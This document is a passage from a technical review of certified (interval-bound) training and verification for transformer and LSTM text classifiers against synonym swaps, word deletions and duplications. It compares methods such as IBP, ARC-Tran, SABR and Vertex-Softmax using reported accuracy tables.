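The LSTM starts 2.9 points ahead of the transformer but loses 5.5 points of clean accuracy with IBP+backward, compared with 3.5 for the transformer. Its gap between clean and verified accuracy is also wider, at 2.8 points. The transformer's smaller drop on this task is perhaps surprising, given how loose interval bounds are in attention layers. With only one layer, however, the looseness has little chance to compound.

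The transformer's 0.8-point lead over the LSTM in verified accuracy is too small to show that transformers do better. The LSTM results vary much more between seeds than the transformer results, and the difference is well within that variation. In the runs with a training budget of one, the LSTM was ahead, with 81.3% clean and 78.6% verified accuracy at six swaps.

Those runs also happen to show how much accuracy varies by chance. IBP ignores the budget, so IBP training for one swap and for six should be the same procedure. The transformer's verified accuracy was 76.9% in one case and 76.6% on average in the other, a difference of one standard deviation. For the LSTM it was 78.2% and 76.2%, so a difference of a point or two between single LSTM runs may be noise.

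### Why the number of swaps hardly matters

In the ordinary transformer, verified accuracy falls steeply as more word swaps are allowed. With forward+backward bounds, allowing a second swap lowers it by 13.8 points, a third by 6.7 and a sixth by only 0.5. Some flattening is expected because the dynamic programme always picks the most harmful swaps first, and short sentences run out of words that have substitutes.

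The decline almost disappears after certified training. Plain IBP's bounds don't depend on the budget, however, so its six identical figures repeat a single measurement and don't show that training reduced the decline.

The rows for IBP+backward are more informative because their final step respects the budget. They are also nearly flat, because the last 15 passes of training use pure IBP, which covers all combinations of swaps. A network that is safe against all combinations is also safe against one swap, so allowing fewer swaps in the test can improve the results only slightly.

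The figures also had little room to vary. Allowing fewer swaps can only make a sentence easier to prove safe, and verified accuracy cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 78.5%. Since verified accuracy at six swaps is 77.4%, the results for smaller budgets must all fall within the 1.1 points between those two figures. The row is therefore flat mostly because the six-swap result is high.

### Keeping the linear bounds to the end

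When β stays at 1 throughout training, the network does not have to be as robust to combinations of swaps that exceed the one-swap budget. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher, at 79.2% compared with 78.5% for the usual schedule.

Even at one swap, the variant trained for a single swap has a verified accuracy of 77.0%, slightly below the 77.3% of the usual schedule. At six swaps its verified accuracy falls to 73.9%, 3.2 points behind the usual schedule. The gaps are larger for the LSTM, where the variant's verified accuracy is 77.3% at one swap and 72.0% at six, compared with 79.0% and 78.6% for the usual schedule.

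This may be partly because the variant still computes its intermediate intervals with IBP, without taking the budget into account. In the usual schedule, the final passes with pure IBP narrow these intervals directly, which also tightens the linear bounds. Without that phase, the training loss affects the intervals only through the slopes and offsets of the linear bounds. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured the interval widths in the two networks.

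The drop from 77.0% to 73.9% might occur because extra swaps break more predictions, or only because the bounds get looser. At six swaps, the true share of safe sentences is between 73.9% and 79.2%, so the variant could be the more robust of the two.

The variant loses 2.8 of the 3.5 points of accuracy although its stated budget is a single swap, so most of the drop does not come from the last 15 passes of pure IBP. This does not show that robustness to one swap inherently lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, because the loose intermediate intervals are still part of the loss.

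### Where the last 0.8 points come from

With a training budget of six, IBP+backward reaches 77.4% verified accuracy and plain IBP 76.6%. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage of training with linear bounds. The 0.8-point difference is too large to be an accident of the random seeds, because with five runs each and standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.30, its standard error is about 0.16 points. But it is still small, about 15 sentences if the test used the standard SST-2 test set of 1,821.

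A more serious problem is that the two rows differ in verification method as well as training method. The commands in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* verify the IBP-trained transformer with IBP, and the one trained with IBP+backward with IBP+backward. The published figures do not include either network tested with the other method. Clean accuracy is practically the same for both, so the whole gain is in how many of the correct answers have a proof, which a better test bound would also increase.

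Between 76.6% and 78.4% of the sentences are safe after IBP training, and between 77.4% and 78.5% are safe after IBP+backward training. Adding linear bounds to the training loss could therefore have improved true robustness by as much as 1.9 points or reduced it by as much as 1.0.

Training plausibly contributes something, because Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of network with IBP on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and still found gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points across four architectures. The evidence for text is weaker. At six swaps, the transformer gained only 0.2 points with a training budget of one, and the LSTM gained 0.4 points with either budget, much less than the variation between seeds.

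Testing each network with both IBP and IBP+backward, and counting a sentence as verified if either proof succeeds, would easily separate the two effects. The linear bounds might not do better on the IBP-trained network. On handwritten digits, CROWN did far worse than intervals on a network trained with IBP. Half of this test needs no training, since auto_LiRPA provides a certified transformer for download and the same script can verify it with plain IBP.

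### A low starting point

The 3.5-point drop in accuracy is measured from a weak baseline of 82.0%. The published commands train the ordinary transformer for only two passes through the data, compared with 25 for the certified one. Longer training might raise the baseline or might just overfit, and there is no indication of how much the baseline varies between seeds. The one-layer transformer that Shi and colleagues trained on SST without the division by σ reached 83.2%, which would make the drop 4.7 points.

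Older methods were even more accurate. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied IBP training to shallow convolutional networks on the same reviews. It cites accuracies of 85.4% from 2013 and 84.3% from 2018, and the LSTM's 84.9% is in the same range.

Pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of general text before training on the task, are much further ahead, and routinely exceed 90% accuracy on SST-2. On another task, *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) reports test accuracies of 91% to 94% for five fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, using data from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. Somebody choosing a sentiment classifier today would therefore give up well over ten points of clean accuracy to get the certified transformer. Less than half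 of that loss would be due to certified training, and the rest to using a network small and simple enough to train this way.

The results for the two architectures weakly suggest that a stronger network would lose more than 3.5 points. The LSTM began 2.9 points above the transformer, but after IBP+backward training its average lead was 0.9 points. If certified training tends to bring networks of this kind to similar accuracies, a better starting point mostly means a larger loss. However, two small networks are little evidence for such a rule, and pretrained word knowledge might lead to a very different result.

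SST-2 may also be a weak test of attention, because words such as "dull" or "wonderful" often settle the label by themselves. A classifier could simply give every word a score and add the scores up. Its exact worst case is easy to compute by replacing each word with the substitute that has the most harmful score. If such a classifier, trained against these swaps, also reached about 77% verified accuracy, the transformer's result would be weak evidence that certified training preserves useful attention. Xu and colleagues do not report such a baseline. A task in which the label depends on how distant words relate would be a harder test, and certified training would probably lose more accuracy on it.

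### Replications and later runs

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the SST-2 training results, though the obstacles are small. auto_LiRPA supplies the data, the training script and trained copies of both the transformer and the LSTM. According to its experiment guide, a single Nvidia GTX 1080Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, is enough for the text models. Anyone can use the trained copies to check the verified accuracy of one network of each type, but confirming the loss of accuracy or the spread over seeds would take new training runs.

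Later work has used the same data mainly to verify networks after training. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), for example, tests its verifier on SST and Yelp transformers with one, two, three and six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model. It measures how large a perturbation the verifier can certify on a given network. It does not train the networks to be verifiable, so it does not show how much certified training would reduce accuracy in transformers with two to six layers.

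## Training against deleted, duplicated and replaced words

Researchers have used interval bounds to train at least three other attention models against synonym swaps, deleted words, and a mix of duplicated and replaced words. They also measured each model's robustness without the bounds, by attacking it or by trying every permitted change. Xu and colleagues did neither, so these experiments make it easier to tell whether training made a model more robust or only made its robustness easier to prove.

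### Synonym swaps in sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues trained a *decomposable attention* model on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Each word attends to all the words in the other sentence but none in its own. A small feed-forward network combines the word's vector with the weighted average of the other sentence's word vectors. The model then adds up the results for each sentence, and another feed-forward network turns the two sums into class scores.

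Only the hypothesis could change. Jia and colleagues applied the language-model filter on substitutes only during testing, so they trained the network on a larger perturbation set than they tested it on.

The comparison methods were ordinary training and data augmentation, which adds four randomly changed copies of each training example. Jia and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words model, which sums the word vectors of each sentence and has no attention. They attacked every network with a genetic algorithm that alters and recombines a population of 60 changed sentences for 40 rounds. The table gives accuracy on all 9,824 test pairs.

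| Training | Attention model, under attack | Attention model, verified | Bag of words, under attack | Bag of words, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Data augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| IBP | 73.7% | 72.4% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Certified training made the attention model provably more robust. At least 72.4% of the pairs are safe after IBP training, while the attack shows that at most 40.3% are safe after ordinary training. After data augmentation, at most 70.8% are safe, although IBP can verify almost none of the predictions. Augmentation does well here partly because hypotheses are short. On long film reviews, where randomly altered copies cover a tiny fraction of the possible changes, Jia and colleagues' best augmented network reached 35.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.0% for the best IBP-trained one.

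Attention brought no benefit here, as the bag-of-words model has a slightly higher verified accuracy without comparing individual words across the two sentences. Jia and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the attention model, so it is unclear whether certified training removed an advantage that attention would otherwise have had. The attention model's clean accuracy after IBP training must be at least 73.7%, since accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy. IBP training lowered the bag-of-words model's clean accuracy from 83% to 79%.

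Interval training can preserve a relation between distant words, at least in an artificial task. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to say whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while every word in between could change to any other word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% verified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. However, the sequences had at most ten words, and the first and last words could not change. The network also needed 50 passes of ordinary training first to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution.

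### Confidence that must not rise when words disappear

A network can also be too insensitive to its input. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a premise about a little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy. A decomposable attention model was 86.4% confident that it implied "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". After they deleted some of the premise's words, the model's confidence rose to 91.9%. For a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, they could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence. Such a model probably relies on shortcuts in the data.

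Welbl and colleagues therefore require that no deletion raises the confidence:

$$P(\hat y \mid x') \;\le\; P(\hat y \mid x) \qquad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

Here ŷ is the class predicted for the full input x, and S(x) contains every version of x with some premise words deleted. A 14-word premise has more than 16,000 such versions. In these experiments, verified accuracy is the share of pairs that the network classifies correctly and for which IBP proves this inequality. The prediction may change after a deletion, so these figures can't be compared with those for synonym swaps.

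Deleting one word needs no interval arithmetic inside the attention layer. The scores of the remaining words stay the same, and their weights only have to grow until they add up to 1 again. If word r disappears, the new weights are

$$p'_{ij} = p_{ij}\,\frac{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_{k\ne r} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The verifier computes the exact result for each possible r and takes the smallest and largest value of every entry.

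There are too many combinations of several deleted words for that. But whichever words remain, the attention output is still an average of their vectors. Each entry c therefore lies between the smallest and largest values found among all the premise words:

$$\min_j b_{jc} \;\le\; o'_{ic} \;\le\; \max_j b_{jc}$$

where b_j is the vector of premise word j. Unlike the usual interval rules, this bound always respects the fact that the weights add up to 1. It also holds for any attention weights at all, which means that it does not depend on the attention scores. Training can tighten it by changing the word vectors but not by changing where the network attends.

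The other half of the model adds up one vector g_j for each premise word. This vector depends on that word and the hypothesis, so deleting other premise words doesn't affect it. Its entries are always positive, because the network uses softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. Removing words can therefore only lower the sum v, and for each entry

$$\min_r g_r \;\le\; v' \;\le\; v - \min_r g_r$$

If three words contribute 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 to an entry, the new sum lies between 0.2, when only the smallest contribution remains, and 1.8, when only the smallest is removed. These limits are exact for a single entry. The full box is looser because different words give the smallest contribution in different entries. IBP then propagates the boxes through the remaining feed-forward layers to compute an upper bound on the confidence.

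Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the upper bound on the correct class's probability exceeds its probability on the full input. During warm-up, the box grows to its full size and the maximum number of deleted words rises from 1 to 48.

The table compares this training method with others on SNLI and on MNLI, a second collection of sentence pairs with longer premises. "After search" is the share of pairs that the network classifies correctly and for which a beam search finds no deletion that raises the confidence. At each step, the search deletes words and keeps the ten best candidates.

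| Training | SNLI clean | SNLI verified | SNLI after search | MNLI clean | MNLI verified | MNLI after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.22% | 2.83% | 3.36% | 60.00% | 7.77% | 8.77% |
| Random deletions added | 76.37% | 5.09% | 6.27% | 62.02% | 1.93% | 4.26% |
| Adversarial, random search | 76.89% | 1.79% | 4.16% | 61.89% | 2.60% | 5.04% |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09% | 5.48% | 23.76% | 58.74% | 0.45% | 7.44% |
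| Entropy regularisation | 77.32% | 5.82% | 6.28% | 60.74% | 8.83% | 9.47% |
| IBP | 75.51% | 18.36% | 19.26% | 44.95% | 17.44% | 19.07% |

Entropy regularisation adds a term to the loss that depends on how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

After ordinary training on SNLI, only 3.36% of the pairs are both classified correctly and free of any violation that the search can find. A perfect verifier could raise verified accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so loose bounds are not the main reason it is low. Most of the gain from IBP training therefore comes from a real change in the network's behaviour.

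IBP training lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points on SNLI but by 15 points on MNLI, to 45%, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. The SNLI figure probably understates the loss, because Welbl and colleagues tuned every model, including the baseline, for verified accuracy.

Adversarial training with beam search may make a network meet the requirement on more inputs than IBP training does, although IBP can verify fewer of them. Welbl and colleagues checked every possible deletion for SNLI inputs of up to 12 tokens. After adversarial training, the network was correct and met the requirement on 31.90% of these inputs, but IBP could verify only 5.13%. After IBP training, the network passed the same check on 20.68%, and IBP verified 19.29%.

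A classifier that ignores the premise would meet the requirement for every pair, because deleting premise words could not change its confidence. Even a classifier that gave every pair the same answer with the same confidence would have a verified accuracy of about a third on SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common. The 18.36% from IBP training is well below that, so verified accuracy under this requirement is a poor measure of language understanding on its own.

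Verification with IBP is fast. Checking 300 SNLI pairs took 3 seconds, compared with 2 seconds to classify them. Beam search took 505 seconds, and an exhaustive search limited to 200,000 versions per pair took almost 13 hours.

### Edits that move the other words

ARC-Tran can handle edits that change the length of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues used it to train the one-layer transformer that they checked exhaustively on SST-2. This transformer is *decoder-only*, like most of today's language models, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. It has two attention heads and classifies the sentence from the last token's output.

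Such edits cause trouble with *position encodings*. Attention has no sense of word order, so a transformer adds a vector p_i to the embedding of the word at position i. If an edit deletes "to" from "to the", "the" moves from the second position to the first. Its input changes from t₂ + p₂ to t₂ + p₁, where t₂ is the embedding of "the". A verifier that kept the old sum would compute bounds for a sentence that cannot occur, and its proof would be invalid. ARC-Tran therefore uses a separate vector for every possible move:

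$$e_{i,j} = t_j + p_i$$

This is the input when original word j ends up at position i. With up to two duplications, for example, a word can move at most two places to the right.

ARC-Tran extends ARC, a method for LSTMs that Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni introduced in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021). An LSTM summarises the words it has read so far in a state vector. ARC computes a separate box of possible states for each number of words processed and each combination of edits used. It computes each new box from earlier ones, either by leaving the next word unchanged or by applying an edit to it. This avoids repeating the calculation for sentences that begin the same way, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) explains. It also lets ARC restrict interval bounds to sentences within a substitution budget, because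 each box corresponds to a known number of edits.

In a transformer, the last token attends to every earlier key and value. The obvious extension, storing boxes for all of them, would not keep track of how many edits have been made. Suppose each word of the sentence "A B" has one substitute, written in lower case, and exactly one word has been swapped. The permitted sentences are "a B" and "A b". The boxes cover both versions of each word, so they also cover "a b", which needs two swaps. If the original words have an attention score of 0 and the substitutes a score of 1, the sum of exponentials in the softmax is e + 1 ≈ 3.72 for both permitted sentences, but the boxes allow anything from 2 to 5.44.

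### Attention as a running average

ARC-Tran avoids storing the list by computing attention one token at a time. Let s_i be the score between the last token's query and the key of token i. The running quantities are g_i, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials so far, and f_i, the weighted average of the values so far. They start at g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁, and each new token updates them:

$$g_i = \log\!\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big), \qquad f_i = v_i\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) + f_{i-1}\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)$$

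Here σ is the sigmoid function. After the last token, f exactly equals the ordinary attention output. In the earlier two-token example, the scores are 2 and 0 and the values are 5 and 4, so the formula gives 4 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.88 = 4.88, as before. A third token with score 1 and value 3 would get weight σ(1 − 2.13) ≈ 0.24 and lower the average to 4.42.

Each step depends only on the previous f and g, so ARC can treat them like an LSTM's state. In the "A B" example, each permitted sentence contributes its own running total of 3.72, and the forbidden sentence is excluded from the calculation. However, the last token's query must be available from the first step, even though an edit may change that token too.

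The recurrence also reduces the looseness that comes from treating attention weights as independent. The two sigmoids always add up to 1, so the update has two equivalent forms with only one sigmoid each:

$$f_i = f_{i-1} + (v_i - f_{i-1})\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) = v_i + (f_{i-1} - v_i)\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)$$

ARC-Tran computes an interval from each form and keeps their intersection. The following table applies this to the two-token example.

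| Bound on the attention output | All inputs ±0.1 | All inputs ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval rules | 4.40 to 5.37 | 2.29 to 7.69 |
| First form | 4.70 to 5.03 | 3.50 to 5.50 |
| Second form | 4.57 to 5.20 | 3.50 to 6.48 |
| Intersection of both forms | 4.70 to 5.03 | 3.50 to 5.50 |
| Weights adding up to 1 | 4.73 to 5.02 | 4.00 to 5.49 |

At ±0.1, the recurrence removes nearly all of the avoidable width. The improvement is even greater when the values are certain and only the scores vary. If every value is exactly 5, the difference in brackets is zero at each step, so the output is exactly 5 however wide the score intervals are. Some looseness remains because each form uses either f_{i−1} or v_i twice, and this looseness can build up from token to token.

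### Proof and exhaustive checking compared

The experiment on SST-2 allowed up to two duplicated words and up to two synonym replacements. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC-Tran with ordinary training, data augmentation, and augmentation with harmful examples found by the HotFlip attack. The exhaustive check gives the exact share of safe sentences.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Exhaustive check | Safe but not proved |
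|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% | 54.26 points |
| Data augmentation | 80.51% | 8.95% | 67.33% | 58.38 points |
| HotFlip augmentation | 79.79% | 14.22% | 71.22% | 57.00 points |
| ARC-Tran | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% | 7.91 points |

The last column directly measures how loose the bounds are. After certified training, the bounds still fail to certify about one safe sentence in nine (7.91 points), compared with six in seven after ordinary training.

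Certified training raises verified accuracy by 55.7 points over ordinary training. Of these, 9.4 points come from additional safe sentences and 46.3 from tighter bounds. HotFlip augmentation gives only 1.5 points fewer safe sentences than certified training, and that difference may be noise because Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Certified training here mostly adds the ability to prove robustness, and its clean accuracy is only 0.7 points lower than that of ordinary training.

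The bounds are still looser than in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the looseness was at most 1.1 points even with six swaps. Duplications may be the cause, since Xu and colleagues' perturbation set kept every word in place, but the networks and training methods also differ. Duplications do seem to be more harmful than synonym replacements. In an earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), raising the limit on duplications from one to four lowered the best-trained model's exhaustive accuracy by 11.4%, while raising the limit on synonym replacements by the same amount lowered it by 1.9%.

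Zhang and colleagues call their results preliminary. They implemented only duplications and synonym replacements, although the method also covers insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring words. Their network has no layer normalisation, and they prove the equivalence with a recurrence for only one layer. In a deeper transformer, later layers need the outputs of many tokens, each with its own query and therefore its own recurrence. Computing attention step by step is also much slower on graphics cards than the usual matrix multiplication.

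No revised version of the May 2024 preprint seems to have appeared. Randomised smoothing is a different approach to the same kind of edits, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. *AdaptDel* (2025) applies it with random deletions to certify predictions against a limited number of deletions, insertions and substitutions, without computing interval bounds through the network.

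## Whether tighter bounds on attention would train better networks

Training with tighter bounds on attention may not produce better networks, even though interval bounds start out very loose there. In convolutional networks, training with tighter bounds has often given worse results. Mao and colleagues list results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in which COLT, which trains with tighter bounds and no intervals, has a verified accuracy of 26.7% at ε = 8/255, compared with 31.0% for IBP. In Kaulen and colleagues' retuned comparison, plain IBP also beat CROWN-IBP at that perturbation size.

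The pattern depends on the size of the perturbation. In Mao and colleagues' results, COLT is well ahead of IBP at ε = 2/255, with 60.7% against 51.3%, although they write that IBP consistently outperforms tighter bounds.

### Why a tighter bound can be harder to minimise

According to Mao and colleagues, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and colleagues, 2022) attributes the pattern to more precise bounds being harder to optimise with gradient descent. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) cites the same paper for the view that IBP produces better-behaved loss functions.

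A bound can hinder training if it is discontinuous, meaning that it can jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN's rule for ReLUs produces such jumps. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 0.99. The negative side is longer, so CROWN uses a flat lower line, and the lower bound on the ReLU is 0. If a small weight change moves the upper end to 1.01, the line switches to slope 1, and the lower bound falls to −1. IBP gives 0 both times. Gradient descent cannot account for such a jump, because the gradient only describes the loss on one side of it. Keeping the slope at 0, as Xu and colleagues suggest for training, removes the jump, so discontinuity cannot fully explain the training problems of every linear bound.

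A bound can also depend on the weights in a very sensitive and complicated way. In a ReLU network, if a step is small enough that no weight changes sign and no interval end crosses zero, IBP's bound on a margin is a linear function of any one layer's weights while the others stay fixed. Linear bound propagation instead uses an upper line for each ReLU with slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the ends of the ReLU's input interval and depend on all the earlier weights. Changing an early weight therefore affects the final linear bound both directly and through the slope of every later ReLU. If backward mode also computes the intermediate intervals, they contain such ratios too, and the dependence becomes more complicated with each layer. IBP+backward avoids this build-up by taking its intermediate intervals from IBP.

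The argument for IBP is weaker in attention layers than in convolutional ones, because IBP's formulas for attention already contain exponentials, ratios and switches between corners. These make the interval loss much less simple, even without tighter bounds.

### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

The restriction on weight signs that Mao and colleagues describe offers another explanation: IBP training makes its own bounds tight, at a cost in accuracy. For ReLU networks, their measure of tightness compares how fast the exact output range and the IBP range grow as a tiny box around the input expands. With one hidden layer it is

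$$\tau=\frac{|W_2 D W_1|\,\mathbf 1}{|W_2|\,D\,|W_1|\,\mathbf 1}$$

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is active at the unchanged input and a 0 for the others, **1** is a vector of ones, and the division is entry by entry. Suppose that two active neurons compute 2x and x, and that the output subtracts one from the other. The exact range grows at rate 1 and the IBP range at rate 3, so τ is 1/3. If the output adds them instead, τ is 1.

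The formula is exact only for tiny boxes. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, its error was at most 0.5% for boxes up to the size of the training perturbation and 2.2% at twice that size.

Random weights give a low τ, about 0.056 for a linear network with 500 hidden neurons. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant doesn't change τ, so the initialisation of Shi and colleagues, which scales the weights to keep interval widths steady, cannot raise it. Training can raise τ only by changing the weights relative to one another.

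The table shows how far each training method does so. PGD is ordinary adversarial training, IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a weak penalty, and SABR applies them to part of the perturbation set. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | τ, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | τ, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
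| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls steadily as τ rises. At the smaller perturbation, the network with the tightest interval bounds also has the lowest verified accuracy, so a strong verifier can prove a network robust even when its interval bounds are very loose. At the larger perturbation, only networks with τ of 0.95 or more exceed 30% verified accuracy.

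Depth makes the adjustment harder. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP, and the share of training images that IBP could verify peaked at seven layers. Widening the seven-layer network kept raising that share, though by less each time. If transformers behave the same way, certified training should work better with a few wide blocks than with many narrow ones.

For the two-token attention example, the same ratio is about 0.29 when all inputs vary by 0.1 and 0.25 when they vary by 0.5. Shifting both values by 4, as before, raises the ratio from 0.29 to about 0.96. A convolutional network has to restrict the signs of its weights to get tight bounds, whereas training could remove some of attention's looseness without limiting what the network can compute. If IBP training already removes this looseness, better bounds would help less than the looseness of an untrained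 network suggests.

### Mixing an attack with interval bounds

Some methods reduce the cost in accuracy by applying less pressure towards tight intervals. SABR runs IBP on a small box around an attacked input instead of on the whole perturbation set. For a fraction λ between 0 and 1, its loss is

$$\overline L_{\text{IBP}}\big(\{x' : \|x'-c\|_\infty\le\lambda\epsilon\}\big), \qquad \|c-x\|_\infty\le(1-\lambda)\epsilon$$

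The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the largest change to any single entry. The centre c lies as close to the attacked input as the second condition allows, which keeps the small box inside the full one. With λ = 1 this is IBP, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives its loss a smaller weight γ:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)+\gamma\,\overline L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y)$$

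In the table, SABR beats IBP at ε = 2/255 by 12.6 points of clean accuracy and 6.4 points of verified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, its clean accuracy is six points higher and its verified accuracy is practically the same. Mao and colleagues also varied λ on a seven-layer network at ε = 2/255. Lowering λ improved both accuracies until it reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5.

These experiments used convolutional ReLU networks, so they don't show how either loss behaves with attention. Both losses need only an attack and interval bounds, which exist for transformers. For synonym swaps, one could shrink each word's box towards the substitute that the attack chose, much as Xu and colleagues shrink it towards the original word during warm-up.

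Judging by the formulas for attention, SABR should suit transformers better than MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP still sends the full box through the softmax. Where the softmax bounds are flat, the queries and keys receive almost no gradient from the interval loss, whatever its weight. SABR narrows the score intervals. In the earlier example with 32 tokens, halving the score radius from 1 to 0.5 lowers the sum of the upper bounds on the attention weights from about 6.2 to 2.6.

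After training, a stronger verifier has to prove that the network is robust, and this is the difficult step for transformers. De Palma and colleagues explain that researchers developed these mixed methods because ReLU networks already had good verifiers that split hard cases into easier ones. Such verifiers are much weaker for attention. Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran one on small attention blocks with four tokens and allowed 600 seconds per case. It proved 12 of 24 cases in one setting and 7 of 24 in another, taking an average of 268 and 395 seconds respectively. A transformer trained with a mixed loss might therefore be quite robust without anybody being able to prove it. This was already true of Welbl and colleagues' adversarially trained attention model on short inputs.

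### The attention bounds of 2026

Several works from 2026 tighten the bounds on attention. They test them on finished networks, but training could in principle use the same formulas.

| Method | What it bounds | Gradient for training | Reported cost | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex-Softmax | weighted average over tokens, given score intervals | exists almost everywhere | 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case on small attention blocks | verification |
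| Conic certificate | one head's output in one direction | not reported, but a related penalty has one | median 22 to 382 seconds per solve on GPT-2 | verification |
| BuFFeT | each query-key product | yes, already used to tune the bound | up to 1,000 optimisation steps in the runs shown | verification |

**Vertex-Softmax** computes the smallest possible weighted average when each score can vary independently within its interval. To make the average small, small values should get high scores and large values low ones, so only the dividing line is unknown. With K tokens sorted by value, Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that the answer is

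$$\min_{0\le m\le K}\; \frac{\sum_{j\le m} v_j e^{\overline s_j}+\sum_{j>m} v_j e^{\underline s_j}}{\sum_{j\le m} e^{\overline s_j}+\sum_{j>m} e^{\underline s_j}}$$

In a small example, three tokens have values 3, 4 and 5, and their scores lie between 0 and 2, between −1 and 1, and between 1 and 3. The softmax-weighted average of the values is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest. Giving the highest score to none, one, two or all three of the tokens, in order of value, produces averages of 4.42, 3.55, 3.64 and 4.42, so the lower bound is 3.55. The usual interval rules bound each weight separately and give 1.24, although no average of these values can be below 3.

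The formula gives gradients that look promising for training. The Vertex-Softmax bound is a minimum of smooth functions, so it is continuous but has kinks. If all three values in the example rise by 1, the bound rises by 1 as it should, while the interval bound rises by only 0.27. However, the gradient of the bound with respect to a score is that score's attention weight times the difference between its value and the bound. When the score intervals are very wide, nearly all the weight goes to the smallest value and this gradient still vanishes. Vertex-Softmax therefore corrects the gradients for the values, but not for queries and keys whose score intervals are already very wide.

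It would also add little computation. In a test on complete transformer blocks, verification took 1.13 seconds per image, of which sorting and searching took about 0.0002 seconds. Most of the rest was spent computing linear bounds on the surrounding operations, which training could replace with IBP. For the 32-token transformer of Xu and colleagues, the search compares 33 candidates, whereas the interval rule adds 32 products.

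Rezazadeh and Davoodi also report margins relevant to the problem of constant outputs. They tested networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones using 16 image patches as tokens. At ε = 0.03, CROWN's average lower bound on the margin was −8.3, and with Vertex-Softmax it was +2.4. When the average is positive, shrinking the output to a constant no longer improves it, so a better softmax bound removed the problem here. On harder tasks, the average stayed negative. With ten classes at ε = 0.02, it rose from −8.9 to −2.9.

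Conic certificates use more information than score intervals. They keep the products of attention weights and token changes as variables in a convex optimisation problem, so they can account for the link between where a head attends and what it reads there. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* reports that they were tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's slopes separately for each input, on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. However, they are too slow to use inside a training loop. Even on synthetic heads with eight-dimensional tokens and at most four keys, a certificate took 0.2 seconds. Bounding all 64 output entries of Xu and colleagues' attention layer above and below for each of 32 tokens would take 4,096 certificates, or about 14 minutes per sentence at that speed.

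The theory also provides a constant that limits how fast the certificate's error grows with the perturbation. The paper suggests using it as a training penalty, since it has a gradient almost everywhere and needs no solver. However, every term in the constant contains the norm of the query-key matrix, so training could reduce the penalty to zero by setting that matrix to zero, which would make the network average all tokens equally.

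For synonym lists, the same paper has an exact method that looks more useful. Fix a candidate for the query word and ask whether the head's output in one direction can exceed a number t. This happens exactly when some choice of the other words makes

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-t) > 0$$

where h_j is token j's value in that direction. Each word contributes its own term, so one can choose the worst substitute for every position separately and then search for the largest possible t. With nine candidates for each of 32 words, one test of t over all query candidates takes about 2,500 terms. It keeps each word's key and value together, which intervals do not. It could also respect a substitution budget, by keeping only the δ most harmful changes, as in Xu and colleagues' dynamic programme.

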